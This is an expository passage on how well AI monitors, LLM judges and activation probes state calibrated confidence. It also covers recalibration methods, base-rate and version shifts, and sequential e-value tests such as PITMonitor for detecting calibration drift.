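The judges' written confidence was poorly calibrated on three tests but well calibrated on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the difference to RewardBench being easy. The judges tend to write high numbers however hard the test is, and most of their verdicts on RewardBench were right. For example, the written confidence of the 8-billion-parameter J1 judge had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007 on RewardBench and 0.263 on JudgeBench.

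Expected calibration error (ECE) can be low on any test where accuracy is high, even if the monitor's stated confidence never varies. A monitor that always states 100% has an ECE equal to its error rate, so if it is right on 97% of cases, its ECE is only 0.03. A low ECE on an easy test should therefore be compared with the error rate before anyone concludes that the monitor is less confident when it is wrong.

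*Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) tested whether the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could explain why a Wi-Fi connection had failed, using recordings of network traffic. The model wrote a confidence of exactly 0.95 in 71% of its drafts, however hard the diagnosis. The sample had 104 cases from 87 recordings, because two experts had reviewed 17 of the recordings and each review counted as a case.

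By the study's measure, 17 of the 104 drafts (16.3%) were wrong. If the stated confidence had been calibrated, there would have been only about five to eight errors, assuming every draft not at 0.95 was at 0.85 or more. The confidence also did little to identify which drafts needed review, with an AUROC of 0.57. With so few errors, the 95% interval for the AUROC is roughly 0.42 to 0.72, so the sample alone can't rule out a moderately useful signal. But most of the drafts stated 0.95, and no threshold can separate drafts with the same score, so the confidence couldn't show which of those to review.

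Every recording contained a real fault, so the test could not measure how often the model would confidently diagnose a fault in a healthy network. Claude models also drafted the reference answers and reconciled the drafts with the experts' notes. If the model repeated its own earlier mistake, the test would count it as correct.

### Probabilities of the answer

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the probability that four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) assigned to their chosen label. The models decided whether a passage answered a search query. The correct answers came from human assessors' grades in two public collections from 2019 and 2020.

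When the models had to choose between "relevant" and "non-relevant", each one's average confidence was above 95% on both correct and incorrect verdicts. The rates of too-high and too-low labels that Yu and colleagues report add up to error rates of 25% to 46% across the models. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by at least 20 percentage points, and by more than 40 in the worst case. A test on 100 passages would be enough to establish a gap of that size. With four grades of relevance, average confidence varied somewhat more, from 87% to 99%.

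Part of the error rate depends on how "relevant" is defined. Under the usual rule for these collections, a passage that people graded as only "related" counts as non-relevant, so a model that calls it relevant is marked wrong. A looser rule would probably have made the models look less overconfident.

A second experiment found overconfidence without relying on human grades. Yu and colleagues showed the models two passages and asked which was more relevant, then repeated the question with the passages in the opposite order. Reversing the order changed the answer in 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model and collection. In about three-quarters of those pairs, the model's confidence exceeded 95% both times. Only one of two contradictory answers can be right, so at most half of these high-confidence answers were correct.

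Yu and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a useful sign of a reliable judgment, but their averages do not fully establish this. When Gemma, one of the four models, compared pairs from 2019, its average confidence was 0.979 on correct choices and 0.963 on incorrect ones. The difference is tiny, but confidence would still have separated the two groups perfectly if every correct choice had scored 0.979 and every incorrect one 0.963. Only the full distribution of scores, or an AUROC, can show how well confidence ranks correct choices above incorrect ones.

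### Models sold as returning probabilities

Decision models return probabilities, which their makers present as a measure of certainty. In October 2026, two audits tested that claim on different tasks.

Liu and colleagues asked five decision models to find five types of false or inconsistent statement in 9,852 items from six datasets. Annotations that came with the datasets supplied the truth. For comparison, gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose language model, judged the same items and wrote its own probability. These are averages over datasets or error types:

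| Models | Average confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Share of errors made at 0.9 confidence or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| jev, pplx, clef and d1 | 0.04–0.12 | 0.083–0.136 | 10–30% |
| gpt-6-luna | 0.18 | 0.187 | 47% |
| gpt-6-sol (written probability) | 0.16 | 0.157 | 69% |

All six models were overconfident on average. The sample supports this conclusion because the datasets were large enough that chance would add at most a few hundredths to a calibrated model's ECE. The study does not show whether answer probabilities are better than written ones, because four decision models did better than gpt-6-sol and one did worse, and it did not test both kinds of probability from the same model.

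The most serious failure was on statements that conflict with a supplied document. At every confidence level from 0.55 to 0.95, gpt-6-luna was right less than half the time on this task. Since there were only two labels, reversing those verdicts would have made more of them correct.

Differences between datasets accounted for 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and differences between decision models for 15%. A buyer who tests a monitor on false facts therefore learns little about its confidence on violations of instructions, where overconfidence was on average twice as large.

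Brom tested one of the same products, Jev, on an easier task unrelated to monitoring, in which it chose the purpose of a short user request from five options. On 1,000 requests in each language, Jev's ECE was 0.020 in Portuguese and 0.019 in English. Jev was right on 94.7% of the Portuguese requests and 96.2% of the English ones, so stating 100% confidence every time would have given ECEs of 0.053 and 0.038. Jev did better than that, but its high accuracy left little room for overconfidence.

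Jev's vendor states that outcomes with a probability of 1.0 should occur 100% of the time. Among answers with a displayed probability of 1.00, 724 of 728 were correct in Portuguese and 776 of 780 in English. A single error would refute the vendor's claim if 1.00 were exact, but the software rounds to two decimals, so a displayed 1.00 can mean anything from 0.995 upwards. If all 728 Portuguese answers had a probability of 0.995, about 3.6 errors would be expected, close to the four that occurred.

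In Portuguese, 819 of the same answers had a confidence of 0.97 or more, and only six of those were wrong. The other 181 contained 47 errors. Because the confidence scores ranked the answers well, a person who reviewed only those 181 would have caught 89% of the errors.

Brom also cites audits that disagree about Jev's calibration. Deußer and colleagues found it well calibrated on 37 datasets, Sharma and colleagues found it systematically underconfident on an artificial benchmark, and Liu and colleagues found it overconfident. These results can all be right because each applies only to the mix of tasks tested.

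A monitor's confidence scores can be useful even when they are badly calibrated, if the operator uses them only to rank verdicts. Liu and colleagues sent the 20% to 30% of verdicts in which the strongest model was least confident to another decision model. Because confidence scores were distributed differently across models, the researchers chose how many verdicts to pass on instead of setting one confidence threshold for all models. On three of the five types of error, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of erroneous and error-free items judged correctly) by 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points over the strongest model alone. The gain was only 0.7 points on violated instructions, and on logical contradictions it was best to pass on no verdicts.

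### Agreement over repeated runs

Agreement was the least predictable of the three methods in the study by Radharapu and colleagues. On human preferences, its ECE was below 0.07 for one judge and above 0.32 for another. On JudgeBench, it understated the accuracy of Qwen, one of the prompted judges, and overstated that of a judge based on Llama.

The network study shows that a model's repeated diagnoses can agree and still be wrong. Henry and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet three times on each recording, asked for three possible diagnoses per run, and took a majority vote of the nine. A single run had missed the fault in 22 of the 104 cases by concluding that there was no problem or not enough evidence. The vote missed it in 52, because many of the nine diagnoses contained the same error. In three of those cases, all nine wrongly found no problem with the connection. In the rest, Henry and colleagues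 report, at least one diagnosis had identified the fault but was outvoted.

Henry and colleagues also built a confidence score that does not rely on what the model writes about itself. It combines three checks: whether the cited network events exist and support the verdict, how far the runs agree, and whether a second model reaches the same diagnosis. With E for the evidence check, S_f and S_v for agreement between runs on the key events and on the verdict, and A for agreement with the second model, the score is

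C = 0.75 × (0.40E + 0.30S_f + 0.30S_v) + 0.25A.

The weights add up to 1, so C lies between 0 and 1, but nobody fitted them to outcomes. The scores ranged from 0.075 to 0.625 and averaged 0.29. Henry and colleagues had set 0.70 as the threshold for accepting a diagnosis automatically, so a person would have had to review every case. After another model had reconciled all the drafts with the evidence and the experts' notes, 96% of the final diagnoses were correct.

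The score also ranked errors poorly. Its AUROC was 0.55 for the majority vote and 0.41 for the final diagnoses. The 0.41 is based on only four errors in 100 cases, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7 and it provides almost no evidence about the score. The 0.55 is based on more errors and is better evidence that agreement did not identify the wrong diagnoses.

Henry and colleagues suggest using the score to find difficult recordings instead. That is plausible for truncated recordings, where several explanations may fit. But 92 of the 103 scored cases were below 0.5, which the study calls low confidence, so an operator who sent all of them to an expert would save very little work.

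### Probes that read activations

Radharapu and colleagues trained probes to estimate whether a judge's verdict is right. They recorded the activations at the last token of the judge's output, marked each verdict as correct or incorrect, and chose the probes' weights to minimise the Brier score. They also asked the judge to write about its uncertainty before giving its verdict, so the probes could pick up hedging in the text as well as other internal signals.

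On JudgeBench, which the probes were not trained on, seven of the eight judges had a lower ECE with a probe than with either other method. Even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance on 620 pairs if its confidence ranged evenly from 50% to 100%. Several of the probes came fairly close to that, at 0.05 to 0.08, but the written numbers were further off, at 0.11 or more.

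The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on thousands of labelled verdicts, while the written confidence numbers and the agreement between runs were not adjusted using any labels. Some of the probes' lead may come from the labels rather than from the activations. A fairer test would first use the same labels to correct the other two methods.

The number of judges for which the probe did best also depends on the measure. Radharapu and colleagues prefer a version of the Kuiper statistic that gives more weight to errors at high confidence. By this measure, the probe did best for all eight judges on JudgeBench, compared with seven by ECE, and for one on RewardBench, compared with none by ECE.

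On RewardBench, the probes mostly understated how often the judges were right. They gave high confidence to fewer verdicts than the written method did, but a larger share of those verdicts were correct. Radharapu and colleagues argue that this caution suits medical or legal uses, where acting on a wrong verdict can have serious consequences. However, correct verdicts with needlessly low confidence may be sent to a human reviewer.

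*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) used probes as the monitor. The probes read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, to estimate whether a conversation was high-stakes, for example because it could lead to serious medical or financial harm. They were trained on about 8,000 artificial examples and tested on 6,461 items from six other datasets, mostly real text. The language model GPT-4o labeled the test items, and people who checked some of the labels mostly agreed with them.

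The best probes distinguished high-stakes cases from the rest about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors, using roughly a millionth of the computation. One probe that learns how much weight to give each token had an average AUROC of 0.916. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%.

The calibration curves lay mostly above the diagonal, meaning the probes' probabilities were mostly lower than the share of cases that GPT-4o had labelled high-stakes. Calibration was particularly poor on a set of mental-health texts and a set of medical dialogues. The medical set had only 86 test items, so its curve is mostly noise. The mental-health set had 540, and the probes were also worse than most of the other monitors at ranking its cases, which suggests a real failure to recognise high stakes in those texts.

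It is less clear whether the probes would understate danger in real use. GPT-4o labelled the test conversations, and a judge with a stricter standard for high stakes would have produced a lower calibration curve from the same scores. McKenzie and colleagues also removed ambiguous cases and made half of each test set high-stakes. Suppose that 40% of the test conversations with a stated probability of 30% were high-stakes. If only 1% of real traffic were high-stakes and the scores otherwise behaved the same way, only about 0.7% of conversations with that stated probability would be high-stakes, and the probe would greatly overstate the danger.

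Because the scores were poorly calibrated, McKenzie and colleagues treated the median score, rather than 0.5, as the point of greatest uncertainty. They sent the cases closest to the median to a more expensive monitor and averaged the two monitors' scores. This often worked better than either monitor alone.

Later work has focused more on improving how such probes are used as alarms than on testing their stated probabilities. Gao's study set alarm thresholds for the same high-stakes task but did not test calibration. Radharapu and colleagues studied calibration in judge probes, but those probes estimate whether a verdict is correct, so the results can't show whether a probe for dangerous conversations is now calibrated.

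### When calibration and discrimination part

Some monitors rank cases well but state the wrong probabilities. In Brom's English test, Jev had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.019. Laya, an open-weight decision model, had an ECE of 0.232 in the version its developer had tuned for such decisions. Yet their confidence separated right from wrong answers almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.894 for Jev and 0.884 for Laya. Laya was underconfident, and a single correction that made all its probabilities more extreme reduced its ECE to 0.022.

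*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) shows that the best-calibrated method need not be the best at finding errors. This benchmark compares six ways of detecting false answers, using 600 answers from four small language models to 150 questions in three subject areas. It treats reference answers as the truth. Several of the methods measure a model's confidence in its own answer. One of them, self-consistency, generates five responses and scores the agreement between each pair by dividing the number of claims they share by the number of distinct claims across both. If two responses each make four claims and share three, their agreement is 3/5, or 0.6.

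Self-evaluation had the highest AUROC, at 0.688, followed by self-consistency, at 0.638. Semantic entropy, which groups several responses by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups, had the lowest ECE, at 0.083. Its AUROC must have been below 0.638, so the method with the most accurate probabilities was worse than two others at picking out false answers.

Semantic entropy was also one of three methods whose raw scores for falsehood were higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones. Cherif corrected the scores before calculating the ECE. Without that correction, a user would have flagged correct answers first. The direction of the scores may also differ for other models, so a user would have to check it on labelled cases.

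The share of false answers was 37 times as high in the worst subject area as in the best. Even if every answer in the worst area was false, the best area had at most about five false answers among its 200, too few to measure any method's calibration or ranking there. The pooled figures may also partly reflect how well a method distinguishes between subjects.

A change of setting can also make confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones without increasing calibration error. Brom cites a study by Fadli and colleagues in which this happened to Jev on Indonesian regional languages. An operator who tracked only ECE would have missed the decline.

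In the network study, Claude Sonnet usually stated a confidence of 0.95 but was right on only about 84% of its drafts, and its confidence was almost no help in identifying the wrong ones. Replacing 0.95 with 0.84 would bring the stated confidence close to the overall accuracy. But an engineer with time to check only 20 of the 104 drafts would still have little basis for choosing them, and a random 20 would include only about three of the 17 errors.

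## Keeping stated confidence right after deployment

Replacing 0.95 with 0.84 in the network study would correct the average confidence only for recordings like those in the test. Every correction of this kind depends on conditions that can change once a monitor is in use, the simplest being how often the event occurs.

### When the event is rarer than in the test

Suppose a monitor is calibrated on a test set in which half the cases contain the event. Among its reports at 90%, the odds that the event is present are 9 to 1. By Bayes' theorem, these odds are a product of two factors:

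odds of the event given the score = [P(score | event) / P(score | no event)] × base-rate odds

The factor in brackets is the score's likelihood ratio. If it stays the same after deployment, only the base-rate odds need replacing:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

In the test set, the odds that a case contained the event were 1 to 1. If 1% of real cases contain it, those odds fall to 1 to 99. A report with 90% confidence had 9 to 1 odds of being right in the test set. Its odds are now 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, so it is right 8.3% of the time. Counting cases gives the same result. If the monitor reports 90% confidence for 45% of cases with the event and 5% of cases without it, then 10,000 real cases produce 45 correct reports at that confidence and 495 wrong ones.

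The bottling replay also needs this correction, because the engineers had added changes to 37% of the shifts, while the factory's base rate is 2%. Reports in the top group were right 75% of the time in the replay, but would be right 9.4% of the time at the factory's base rate.

The correction has to start from a calibrated number. The monitor stated an average of 92% for that top group, and correcting the 92% instead of the 75% would give 29%, about three times too high. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, point out that modern neural networks are usually not calibrated. They found that recalibrating on the old data first and then correcting for the base rate worked very well.

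Engineers often don't know the new base rate, but they can estimate it from the monitor's stated probabilities alone. A method by Saerens and colleagues starts with the old base rate as its estimate, corrects every stated probability for that estimate, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the next estimate, and repeats. Suppose a monitor calibrated at a 50% base rate states either 90% or 10%, and after deployment 18% of its reports are at 90%. The successive estimates are 24%, 16% and 13%, eventually settling at 10%. At that base rate, the correction changes a stated 90% to 50%.

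All this assumes that the event's base rate changes but scores keep the same distribution among cases with the event, and likewise among cases without it. Statisticians call this label shift. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes it from covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but each input is as likely as before to come with the event. If a factory runs more of its older machines, changes may become more common, but a monitor that already accounts for machine age could still give the right probability for each work shift. Correcting its probabilities for the higher base rate would then make them wrong.

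Labelled cases from after deployment can show whether the assumption holds. In the replay, 10 of the 126 unchanged shifts (8%) scored above 80%. If 100 of 500 unchanged live shifts (20%) did so, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference, and the likelihood ratios from the replay would no longer apply. This problem is likely when a test set leaves out ambiguous cases, as the one for the high-stakes probes did, because ordinary traffic includes them.

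A weaker check needs no labels. Under label shift, the overall distribution of scores must be a mixture of the two old distributions. In the example with two scores, between 10% and 90% of reports must have a score of 90%, so a share of 4% would rule out label shift. A share of 18% is compatible with label shift but doesn't prove it.

When the assumption holds, the correction works well. In a simulated example in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), the uncorrected probabilities were clearly off the diagonal of the reliability diagram. Correcting them with estimated base rates moved them almost exactly onto the diagonal, and the true base rates were hardly any better.

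### Temperature, logistic and isotonic maps

If the probabilities are wrong for other reasons, engineers can learn a correction from labelled outcomes. Each common method replaces a stated probability s with a new one. The first two use the log-odds, logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)).

Temperature scaling divides logit(s) by a single number T. With T = 2, 90% becomes 75% and 10% becomes 25%, while 50% stays at 50%. It can therefore make a monitor's probabilities more or less extreme, but it can't correct probabilities that are too high across the whole range.

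A logistic map, also called Platt scaling, changes logit(s) to a × logit(s) + b. Changing b moves all the probabilities up or down. The base-rate correction is a logistic map with a = 1 and b equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the two base-rate odds. For both methods, a program usually chooses the numbers that minimise log loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to what actually happened.

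Isotonic regression uses the fitted curve of a CORP diagram as the map. It can follow any rising shape, but it must estimate each step's height from the data.

These are the results of fitting all three to the 200 replayed shifts, with each report counted as its group's average:

| Stated | Observed | Temperature, T = 1.49 | Logistic, a = 0.65, b = −0.32 | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 10% | 14% | 11% | 10% |
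| 30% | 30% | 36% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 45% | 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 70% | 60% | 64% | 56% | 60% |
| 92% | 75% | 84% | 78% | 75% |

Temperature scaling leaves the top group 9 points too high, because lowering it more would push the lowest group even further above its observed frequency. The logistic map is within 4 points in every group. Isotonic regression matches every observed frequency exactly, but it would match any set of frequencies that rose from group to group.

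Testing a map on the outcomes used to fit it is therefore misleading. The isotonic map has an expected calibration error of zero on these 200 shifts by construction, but its top step is based on only 40 reports, 30 of them right, so the 95% interval for the true rate at that step runs from 59% to 87%. Engineers should fit the map on one set of trials and run the final test on another. If they also compare several maps and keep the best, they need a separate set of trials for that comparison, because choosing the map that does best on a set of trials also fits the choice to those trials.

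A more flexible map needs more outcomes to fit. Temperature scaling estimates one number from all the reports, so a few dozen outcomes can help. With isotonic regression, estimating the value of a step near 75% to within 5 percentage points takes about 290 reports on that step alone.

Recalibration, like any rescaling of the score, changes when the alarm sounds unless the threshold is rescaled too. If the bottling monitor raises its alarm at 0.80 and the engineers install the logistic map without moving the threshold, the alarm will sound only when the original probability reaches about 0.93. Whether they should move the threshold depends on how they chose it. If they calculated 0.80 from the costs of acting and of ignoring a change, they should keep it, because the formula requires a calibrated probability and the lost alarms were not worth acting on. If they chose 0.80 because it caught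 enough changes in tests, they should lower it to 0.64, the value that the map gives to an original 0.80.

### Maps carried from one task to another

A company may have labels for one task and want to use the resulting map on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested this with 13 language models acting as judges. Each judge read an answer from a small language model and wrote a number from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be correct. The eight tasks included mathematics, code, summaries and yes/no questions, with 40 answers each. The full audit covers 1,176 transfers from one task to another.

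The main results cover 448 transfers by eight of the judges. For each transfer, Afrin and Shihab fitted maps on 24 labelled answers from the old task and tested them on 24 answers from the new one. For comparison, they fitted maps on 16 separate labelled answers from the new task. Negative changes in the Brier score are improvements on the judge's original numbers:

| Map | Labels used to fit it | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
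|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 from the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Logistic | 24 from the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | 24 from the old task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Logistic, then estimated base-rate correction | 24 from the old task | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature | All seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Logistic | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

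Sixteen labels from the new task gave the best average result, but the lead over temperature scaling on the seven other tasks is too small to be reliable with only eight judges and eight tasks. Logistic maps gained much more from new labels. With labels from the old task, their offset b probably reflected how often answers were correct on that task, and that rate did not carry over to the new one.

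The original numbers had an average Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 that a judge would get by always stating 50%. Even the best map only lowered the average to about 0.243. Temperature scaling may therefore have helped mainly by moving very overconfident numbers towards 50%, and the result doesn't show that 16 labels are enough to calibrate a good monitor.

Reusing logistic maps from old tasks was riskier for judges that started with better Brier scores (lower is better). Four newer judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters started with an average score of 0.299, and the maps made their scores worse in 55% of transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232, and the maps made its score worse on average, while 16 labels from the new task improved it by 0.052.

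The base-rate correction failed because more than the base rate had changed. When Afrin and Shihab changed only the share of correct answers in an artificial test, correcting with estimated rates lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and correcting with the true rates lowered it to 0.173.

The difference in the share of correct answers between the old task and a new one can't reliably identify a bad transfer. Afrin and Shihab found only a weak link between this difference and the harm from a logistic map (a correlation of 0.25, with an interval that includes zero), and the correlation fell to 0.09 with answers from a second model. The share of correct answers can stay the same even when calibration fails. Suppose a judge assigns 25% confidence to half the answers and 75% to the other half, and is calibrated on the old task. On one new task it is still calibrated. On another, the answers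 at 25% are right 75% of the time and those at 75% are right 25% of the time. Half the answers are correct on all three tasks, but the judge is off by 50 points at both confidence levels on the last one.

Unlabelled cases can't show whether a monitor's stated confidence is still right. If a judge gives every answer in a new task the same score, the unlabelled data would look the same whether 25% or 75% of the answers were correct. Any confidence that a calibration map assigns to that score will be at least 25 points off in one of the two cases. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) acknowledges that its own method has the same limit, since no audit without labels can detect a change that affects only the labels.

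The audit also shows that keeping an old threshold can make decisions worse when confidence is adjusted with a map fitted on other tasks. Under a rule that accepted answers at a confidence of 0.5 or more, a logistic map of this kind cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37%, and the expected loss from the decisions rose. Keeping the 0.5 threshold would have been sensible if the map had produced calibrated probabilities, but it did not.

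### A new version of the monitor

The monitor can change even when the task stays the same. If a company uses a language model through a provider's service, the provider may replace the model with a new version, and a map fitted to the old version's stated confidence may not suit the new one.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured the size of such changes in essay grading. Twelve language models scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model scored every essay three times, which allowed five comparisons between an older and a newer model:

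| Change of version | Average change in score for the same essays |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

All five changes are larger than chance would explain. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two equally good year groups, it would have seen scores fall by 133 points, about three-quarters of the standard deviation of the human scores. The two versions correlated almost equally well with the human scores, at 0.51 and 0.53. A check of ranking alone would have missed the change, because a shift in level does not affect correlation, just as rescaling probabilities does not affect AUROC.

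The study uses essay scores rather than probabilities, so it doesn't measure whether new versions change a monitor's calibration, but it does show that a fixed threshold can change its meaning when the version changes. The remedy is also similar. When Sunkavalli adjusted each version to match human scores on 100 essays, the false fall of 133 points shrank to 0.1 on average, and 95% of such adjustments would leave an error of at most 13 points.

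Removing the average shift did not make the judges accurate on individual essays. With a pass mark of 600, the original Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, taking the human scores as correct. After it was adjusted using 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still misjudged about a quarter of all essays.

Detecting a version change takes fewer essays. Sunkavalli compared both versions' scores on the same 20 essays with a paired t-test, which detected each of four shifts at least 86% of the time. The score differences between versions had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so the average difference over 20 essays has a standard error of 10 to 23 points. A 133-point shift is easy to detect with 20 essays, but the 19-point shift for Opus took about 100 essays to detect reliably.

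This comparison needs no new human scores, but it doesn't show which version is closer to the truth. It also needs the old version's output. During the study, the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4, so anyone who hadn't saved its scores could no longer make the comparison. For a monitor that states probabilities, engineers can keep a fixed set of trials with known outcomes, save each version's probabilities on them, and repeat the calibration tests before deploying a new version.

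### Evidence that engineers can check at any time

Other changes come without notice, so someone has to keep checking the monitor against new outcomes. Running a binomial test after every report would eventually flag a calibrated monitor as miscalibrated, for the same reason that repeated drift tests produce false alarms. E-values can be checked after every report without this problem.

An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim being tested is true. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* describes it as the money a sceptic has after starting with 1 and betting against the claim. If the claim is true, the sceptic can't expect to make a profit, so a large final sum is evidence against the claim.

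If a monitor's 90% reports are right 90% of the time, the fair odds against a wrong report are 9 to 1. A sceptic of this claim starts with €1 and, before each outcome is known, bets one ninth of the current capital that the report is wrong. The capital falls to 8/9 of its value if the report is right and doubles if it is wrong, because a winning bet earns nine times the stake. If the claim is true, the capital is multiplied on average by 0.9 × 8/9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.

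Suppose that six of the first 15 reports are wrong:

| Reports so far | Wrong so far | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | €0.70 |
| 4 | 1 | €1.40 |
| 8 | 3 | €4.44 |
| 11 | 3 | €3.12 |
| 13 | 5 | €12.47 |
| 15 | 6 | €22.17 |

By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the chance that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the sceptic can reject the claim as soon as the capital reaches €20, here at report 15. To see why, suppose the sceptic stops once the capital reaches €20, and let P be the chance that it ever does. The expected capital is then at least €20 × P. But no choice of when to stop can make fair bets profitable on average, so the expected capital is at most the initial €1, and P is at most 1/20. The engineers can therefore check the capital after every report and stop whenever they like.

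This freedom makes the test somewhat less powerful. If 84 of exactly 100 reports are right, the one-sided binomial test rejects the claim, but the capital is only €3.31. The capital would be at least €20 at that point only if 81 or fewer reports were right. If the true rate is 80%, however, the capital first reaches €20 after about 75 reports on average, and much sooner if the errors come early.

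The size of the stake also matters. One ninth is the best stake if the true rate is 80%. If the true rate is 87%, the claim is still false, but this sceptic tends to lose money because the stakes are too large for such a small error. Practical methods therefore adjust the stake using earlier outcomes. The sceptic must place each bet before the outcome is known, since betting afterwards would make money even against a perfectly calibrated monitor.

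The sceptic can also split the initial €1 between two bettors, one who bets on too many errors and one who bets on too few. Their combined capital is still a valid e-value. *Bet on Features* (2026) uses this kind of average for quantile forecasts and also lets the bets depend on features of each case. On the bottling lines, for example, a sceptic who bets only on reports from the older line could detect overconfidence there even if reports from all the lines together were right 90% of the time.

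### Betting against the whole range

*A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (Henzi, Puke and colleagues, 2022) uses isotonic regression to place the bets for probabilities of a yes/no event. The program estimates from earlier cases how often the event occurs at each stated probability, then bets that the next outcome will follow this estimate rather than the stated probability. In theory, the method can detect almost any kind of miscalibration. In simulations, a practical version detected slight miscalibration with realistic amounts of data but had less power than the standard Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares observed and expected counts in groups.

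Some monitors forecast a quantity, such as tomorrow's average fill weight, as a full probability distribution. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) tests such forecasts with the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the probability the forecast gave to values up to the one that occurred. If the forecast gave a 30% chance of 500 grams or less and the weight was 500 grams, the PIT is 0.30. For a calibrated forecaster, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. They cluster at both ends if the forecasts are too narrow, in the middle if the forecasts are too wide, and on one side if the forecasts are biased.

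Arnold and colleagues fit a smooth curve, such as a beta distribution, to the earlier PIT values and use its height at the next value as the e-value. Suppose earlier values have clustered near 1, so the curve's height at 0.95 is 1.4. If the next PIT value is 0.95, the sceptic's capital grows by 40%. The program doesn't bet on the first ten values because early estimates of the curve are unreliable.

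In one of their examples, a forecaster is biased in one direction for six months and in the other for the next six. The PIT values could look evenly spread over the full year, so a single test planned for the end of the year might miss the bias. A sceptic who follows the forecasts as they come in could already have enough capital to reject calibration after the first six months. In simulations, the e-values had about as much power as existing tests, which don't allow continuous checking.

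*Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) extends the approach to maps of wind speed over Europe. It reduces each map to a single number, such as its average, and then checks where the observed value ranks among the forecast values.

### PITMonitor and changes in calibration

Engineers who already know that a monitor is slightly miscalibrated may only want to know when its calibration changes. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) proposes a program for this called PITMonitor, which tests whether the distribution of PIT values stays the same, whatever its shape.

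PITMonitor ranks each new PIT value among all values so far and converts the rank to a number between 0 and 1. Every rank is equally likely as long as the PIT values are independent and nothing changes. The program sorts these numbers into 100 bins and bets that new ones will fall where earlier ones did. If 3% of the earlier numbers fell into one bin instead of the expected 1%, a new number in that bin triples the capital.

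Since nobody knows when a change will start, PITMonitor divides its initial capital among all possible starting times: 1/2 for the first reading, 1/6 for the second, 1/12 for the third and so on. These shares add up to 1. PITMonitor raises an alarm when the total capital reaches 20, so by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%. Late starting times receive so little capital that a bet starting at reading 2,501 would have to grow about 125-million-fold to trigger the alarm on its own.

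Farran compared PITMonitor with seven other drift detectors on 10,000 simulated streams for each of three kinds of change. A neural network forecast a quantity for 2,500 readings before the change and 2,500 after it. The change came all at once, gradually over 500 readings, or in three steps that each affected more of the possible inputs. These are the results for the four detectors with few false alarms:

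| Detector | False alarms before the change | Detected: sudden, gradual, stepwise | Average delay in readings: sudden, gradual, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2%, 96.2%, 96.2% | 77, 189, 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1%, 99.1%, 99.1% | 27, 27, 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 94.0%, 94.0%, 52.5% | 60, 168, 2,032 |
| DDM | 9.2% | 90.8%, 90.0%, 22.0% | 405, 666, 2,050 |

PITMonitor detected the change in every stream where it had not already raised a false alarm. The other four detectors raised false alarms in around 90% of streams or more. Farran ran all seven competitors with their default settings, though, and tuning might have helped.

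ADWIN, which compares recent data with older data, did better than PITMonitor on every measure in the table. But its 0.9% applies only to these 2,500 readings and could grow in a longer stream, while PITMonitor's 5% limit holds for a stream of any length. PITMonitor should also detect a change in confidence that leaves accuracy the same. The simulation doesn't show how useful this is, because its changes also made the network's forecasts less accurate, which ordinary detectors can also detect.

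After an alarm, PITMonitor estimates when the change began. The average error was 1.2 readings for sudden changes and 6.8 for gradual ones. For stepwise changes it was 1,839, because the program usually picked the strongest step rather than the first.

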